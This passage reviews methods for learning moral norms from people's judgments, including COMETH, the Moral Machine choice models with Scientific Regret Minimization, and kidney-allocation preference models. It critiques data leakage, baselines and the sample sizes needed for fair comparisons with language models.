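*Morality is Contextual* (2025) comes closest to learning a norm in this way from moral judgments. It combines people's judgments with probabilistic clustering and a language model to find readable descriptions of the contexts that affect a verdict. It uses 60 scenarios, 20 each about killing, breaking the law and deceiving. The general rules against these actions come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, so the method only has to learn when circumstances change the verdict. Starting with the general rules is sensible because most people already know that killing is wrong and disagree mainly about the exceptions.

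Readable principles can also make moral verdicts worse. In one example from *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), a model predicted people's verdict correctly on its own but got it wrong when told to reason from ethical frameworks, because it applied abstract principles too rigidly. In another example, the same instructions corrected a mistake. Principles drawn from people's own verdicts on similar cases, rather than from frameworks the researchers supplied, might fit better.

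Wrong labels would affect these methods differently. ALBI looks for a rule that fits every example, so a mistaken verdict causes the same problem as in older ILP systems. Inverse Constitutional AI counts right and wrong votes, so a principle can survive a few bad labels, but the count doesn't show whether a wrong vote comes from a rater's mistake or a real exception.

Researchers could also use these tools to make the comparison missing from Chen and Zhang's work on precedents. They could have a language model write principles from a few hundred of a community's past decisions, then give one group of judges the principles and another group the decisions. Because both groups would have the same evidence, any difference in their accuracy on new cases would come from its form.

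## Testing whether a learned norm generalizes

Testing a learned norm requires cases that had no influence on it, and a case can influence a norm even if the learner never trains on it. Suppose a designer reads 100 labelled cases, notices that the label of one depends on a broken promise, and adds "broken promise" to her list of features. She then trains the learner on 80 cases and tests it on the other 20, including the one about the promise. The learner may get that case right only because she had read it. To prevent this, she has to set the test cases aside before anyone chooses features, writes candidate rules or adjusts settings.

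Repeated cases cause a similar problem. In the kidney studies, six choices came up in every session. If a researcher splits such data at random, answer by answer, the same choice will land in both the training set and the test set, and a learner that has only memorized it will seem to generalize. Splitting by case is safer because it keeps all the answers to a case in the same set. Published test cases may also end up in the training data of later language models. *MOREBENCH* (2025), the set of dilemmas with philosophers' rubrics, holds back 500 of its 1,000 dilemmas as a private test set for this reason.

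Tests should give separate scores for familiar cases, new combinations of known features, and cases with new features, because a single score can hide different kinds of failure. To test new combinations, the tester can choose one, such as accidental harm to someone who had consented, and leave every example of it out of training.

Rival methods should also receive the same labelled cases. If one method learns from 50 verdicts and another gets only a question, the result may show only that verdicts are useful. A language model should also take the test without any labelled cases, for comparison. How the cases are presented can also change a model's answers. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine language models to choose between two patients in 14 cases. When they shuffled the order of the cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its preferred patient in 43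 percent of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

### The lowest and highest scores to expect

Random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy with two possible answers and 33 percent with three. A learner that always gives the most common verdict can do much better. If 70 percent of the test cases are judged "wrong", it scores 70 percent without having learned anything about particular cases.

The highest possible score depends on how much people agree. In the 14 kidney cases that Dickerson and colleagues used, 17 percent of people's choices went against the majority. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would therefore be right about individuals' choices 83 percent of the time, and no model given only the two patients' descriptions could do better without information about the person choosing. Measures of agreement should also account for agreement by chance. When two experts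 checked whether models' answers met the criteria in *MOREBENCH*, their agreement was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Accuracy also changes with the number of training cases. A method with strong built-in assumptions usually does well with few cases but soon levels off, while a flexible one does badly at first and keeps improving as cases are added. Which method scores higher may therefore depend on the number of cases used, so it is better to test several numbers and plot the results.

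### How many test cases a comparison needs

Suppose one method judges 60 percent of new cases correctly and another judges 65 percent correctly. If each gets its own 100 test cases, the worse method will score as high as the better one, or higher, about a quarter of the time. The standard formula for the number of cases each method needs is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

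p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For accuracies of 60 and 65 percent, n is roughly 1,470 test cases per method.

The tester needs fewer cases if both methods judge the same ones, because then only the cases that exactly one method gets right can distinguish the two. If the better method alone is right in 10 percent of cases and the worse one alone in 5 percent, about 470 shared cases are enough. If those figures are 15 and 10 percent, the tester needs about 780.

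Variations on one story provide less evidence than the same number of separate stories. Suppose a tester writes 147 dilemmas and makes ten versions of each, for a total of 1,470. If a method's results on versions of the same dilemma correlate at 0.3, the full set provides about as much evidence as 400 independent cases.

Few of the moral tests described so far come near these numbers. An and Du used 50 test dilemmas, and GenEth's test had 11 new questions. With 50 separate cases per method, a tester has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about as large as that between 60 and 85 percent.

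### Fifteen million decisions about driverless cars

Sample size was no problem for Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, who used 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine website. In each one, an empty car had to kill one of two groups of pedestrians. Their main choice model gives each group a value:

$$v = \sum_i u_i\, l_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m.$$

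The first sum adds up the weights of the characters in the group, where l is the number of characters of type i and u is the weight of that type. The second applies two principles, one against making the car swerve and the other against saving people who are crossing illegally. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference between the two values into a probability. The model has 22 weights, one for each of the 20 character types and two principles.

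The choice model was compared with a neural network that had over 3,000 adjustable parameters. Both received the same facts about each dilemma, but the network had to learn some things that were built into the choice model, for example that a girl is worth the same on either side of the road.

The comparison was fair in that both methods learned from the same decisions, the researchers tried many sample sizes, and they split the data by dilemma so that no test dilemma appeared in training. However, every test dilemma recombined characters from the training data, so the study measured generalization to new combinations, not to new features.

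The choice model did almost as well with small samples as with large ones. The network did poorly with small samples but overtook the choice model as the samples grew. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), the preliminary version of the study, gives the clearest figure for when this happens. The network's performance levelled off, ahead of the choice models, once it had more than 100,000 decisions. At 13 decisions per visitor, 100,000 decisions require about 7,700 people.

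This result strongly supports building in knowledge when only a few judged cases are available. But the figure of 100,000 is specific to this task, in which each label was one person's answer and people often disagreed. A network might catch up sooner with cleaner labels. This network also started with no knowledge, unlike a pretrained language model.

| Model | Accuracy on new dilemmas |
|---|---|
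| Two principles, no character weights | 63.0% |
| Character weights, no principles | 71.9% |
| Both (22 weights) | 75.6% |
| Both, plus six principles about how the groups differ | 76.0% |
| Final choice model, after three more rounds of additions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

With all the data, the network scored only 1.2 points higher than the 22 weights. The last row is an estimate of the highest possible score, made by looking up what most people chose in each dilemma. This estimate is somewhat too high because the lookup uses the same answers it predicts. If only one person had judged a dilemma, the lookup would be right by definition.

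### Using the network to find missing principles

The additions in the table came from a procedure that Agrawal and colleagues call Scientific Regret Minimization. Researchers usually try to improve a simple model by looking at the cases where its predictions are furthest from the data, but in a very large dataset, many of those cases are flukes. In the case with the largest error, a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Over 99 percent of the 649 people who saw this dilemma let the humans die. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 percent did. A researcher who added a principle to explain the odd result would have made the model worse.

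The difficulty follows from how the errors add up. Let y be the observed answer, f the value it would have without noise, g the simple model's prediction, and σ² the variance of the noise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-g)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(f-g)^2\right] + \sigma^2.$$

Improving the model can reduce only the first term on the right. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model's predictions with the network's predictions instead of with the data. This replaces the noise with the network's errors, which shrink as the dataset grows. They treated the point where the network overtook the choice model as a sign that they had enough data for this to work.

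In one case the researchers found, a pregnant woman was crossing illegally in front of the car and a cat was crossing legally on the other side. In the preliminary study, 78 percent of people chose to save the woman. The network predicted 80 percent, but the choice model predicted only 41 percent, because its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the extra value it gave a woman over a cat. The researchers added a principle that people come before animals, regardless of who is breaking the law. In further rounds, they added principles about age, sex, pregnancy and other differences, along with exceptions to these principles.

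In the preliminary study, six such principles raised the choice model from 76.3 to 77.1 percent, close to the network's 77.4. In the larger study, the same six closed only a third of the gap, and closing the rest took three more rounds. The published list for the final model has 211 weights. Anyone can look up a single weight, but working out by hand how they combine in a particular dilemma would be hard.

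Having people read the errors seems to have helped. A statistical search that started with all pairs and triples of the original features, 1,562 terms in all, reached 75.8 percent, below the model with six added principles. Agrawal and colleagues also gave those six principles to the network as extra inputs. It then did better with small samples and about the same with large ones.

Two features of the study make the final result a weaker test. The researchers kept the test dilemmas out of training but do not say whether they also kept them out of their search for principles. Any overlap probably made little difference with millions of decisions and 211 weights, but it could matter a lot with a few hundred cases. The six principles also match six of the contrasts that the website's designers used to build the dilemmas, such as old against young, so they might help less with dilemmas built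 another way.

The choice model had needed an exception to its rule about people and animals when the people were criminals. Experiments with about 2,000 new participants provided some independent support for this exception. As predicted, participants choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals less often than other people, by 9 to 24 percentage points. The fact that the exception makes the model more accurate is not in itself a reason for a car designer to copy it.

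The procedure depends on somebody noticing what the errors have in common, and *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) uses a language model for this. The language model receives the simple model's code and the cases that the simple model gets wrong but a large predictive model gets right, then suggests a replacement. An automated search could use test cases as easily as training cases, so the researcher would have to withhold the test cases before the search starts.

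### Predicting one person's choices

Most projects will have hundreds of decisions at most. That is closer to what Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) had for each participant in the kidney studies in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. They trained a separate model for each person on 70 percent of that person's answers and tested it on the other 30 percent, repeating this 20 times.

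The proposed model assumes that a person first simplifies each feature and then adds up the results. It might learn, for example, that somebody cares whether a patient has dependents but not how many. The effect of a feature may also depend on one other feature. The models compared with it included logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight, and a small neural network.

| Model | First study, 15 people | Second study, 40 people | Simulated people |
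|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify, then add | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The models in the table all had the same features and labels, so their results differ because of their assumptions. For real people, the structured model was at most one point ahead of logistic regression. Its lead was larger for the simulated people, whom the researchers had programmed to use thresholds and similar shortcuts. The neural network trailed by one to four points, which fits the Moral Machine result that flexible models need more data.

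Accuracy also failed to reflect much of the difference between the models. For one participant, the structured model was right 78 percent of the time and logistic regression 76 percent. But only the structured model showed that having one dependent instead of none mattered far more to this person than having two instead of one, and that extra years of life counted only for patients with no dependents. Testing which model had learned the person's norm would require cases that distinguish these rules, such as a choice between patients with one dependent and three.

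### COMETH against prompted language models

The largest reported advantage for built-in structure in a test on moral cases comes from *Morality is Contextual*. Its dataset has 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six actions. Each of 101 people judged 50 scenarios, choosing "blame", "neutral" or "support". The paper's method, COMETH, matched the majority verdict about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for language models that simply gave their own verdict.

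That leaves about 17 judges per scenario. In one, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. The published percentages correspond to ten people supporting him, four neutral and three blaming him, so the correct answer is "support". Labels from such small panels can easily be wrong. If the public splits 60 to 40 between two verdicts, a panel of 17 will favour the less popular one about one time in five.

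COMETH first uses a language model to reduce each scenario to its main action. For each action, it then groups scenarios that received similar patterns of verdicts. A language model reads these groups and, without using moral terms, lists five features for each, such as "armed attacker" or "late at night". Finally, a statistical model learns how much each feature counts, assigns a new scenario to a group and predicts that group's most common verdict.

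The baseline language models received only the scenario and a request for a verdict, while COMETH also had people's verdicts on dozens of scenarios about the same action. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of structure from the benefit of having those verdicts.

The 30 percent figure is also strange because guessing among three answers would score about 33 percent. This is partly because the smaller models often failed to give any of the three answers. Llama 8B failed about 35 percent of the time, and the published tables average near 30 percent only if these failures count as mistakes. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 8B and Qwen 80B (the numbers are sizes in billions of parameters), and none was among the strongest available. Qwen always answered in the right form, so its results give the cleanest comparison. The figures below are averages over the different prompts.

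| Action | Qwen alone, no labels | COMETH with Qwen | COMETH with features chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% | 90% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% | 44% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% | 74% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% | 94% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% | 32% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% | 20% |
| Average | 45% | 59% | 59% |

The average gain is 15 points, half the claimed difference, and it comes entirely from three actions. On the other three, COMETH did worse than Qwen with no labels. Qwen's low score on euthanasia suggests that it disagreed with these participants about the whole practice. A few labels in its prompt might have corrected that without any groups or features. The study also doesn't compare COMETH with a simple baseline that always gives the most common verdict for each action. If people supported most of the killings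 done to protect somebody, that baseline would score well on those cases too.

The training and test cases were also not fully separate. COMETH held out two scenarios at a time while learning the weights. But by the paper's description, it formed the groups and features from all 50 scenarios for an action, including the two held out and the verdicts on them. Some of the features for stealing, such as "fruit from stall" and "bicycle for transport", look like descriptions of single scenarios. A clean test would require forming the groups and features again each time, without the held-out pair.

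The last column of the table provides a partial check because it uses features the designers chose by hand while writing the scenarios, before anyone had judged them. The wording of these features cannot have carried information about the verdicts, yet the average was still 59 percent. Leaked features are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although the groups still depended on the held-out verdicts. Results for single actions differed greatly between the two sets of features. The hand-chosen features were 40 points better for illegal protest and 47 points worse for killing to protect.

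A smaller experiment compared COMETH's statistical model with other models given the same features and labels. On a separate set of 50 scenarios about stealing, it put 82 percent in the right group, compared with 54 percent for the best standard classifier. Fifty cases are enough to detect a difference that large. But the model compares each scenario with a profile of each group's features, and the paper says these profiles cover all the scenarios in the group. If they included the held-out pair, COMETH's model had information about the correct group that the other models lacked.

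### The comparison nobody seems to have run

No study from 2026 appears to have given a rule-learning method and a frontier language model the same few judged moral cases and then compared their verdicts on new ones. Dickerson and colleagues came closest in 2025, with language models from 2024 and 2025. When they put 20 of a person's choices about who should get a kidney in the prompt, the models' predictions of that person's other choices improved little or not at all. Simple learners fitted to the same 20 choices did much better. Each patient was described by a short list of features, which suits simple learners and gives a language model little chance to use its knowledge of the world. Fine-tuning on a small set of human choices brought language models closer to the public's decisions, so prompting may have been a poor way to teach them.

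Recent studies of other kinds of rules have carried out parts of the missing test. Benterki and colleagues gave current language models and the inductive logic programming system Popper the same examples, but none of the tasks involved moral norms. NormGym tested frontier models on invented norms, but did not compare them with a system that searches a list of candidate rules.

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) uses text games with hidden rules and tests whether players can state the rule as well as act on it. Models that stated rules better also tended to play more efficiently (rank correlation 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people). Some models may have succeeded by recalling examples they had seen, without working out the rule. A moral test that recorded only verdicts would not show this difference.

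The missing test would need norms that are built from ordinary features such as harm and consent but could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Each method could learn from 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 cases, once with correct labels and once with one label in ten wrong, and then judge the same 500 or more new cases. The test would also need many different norms, because a learner that considers only conjunctions would score very well if every hidden norm were a conjunction.
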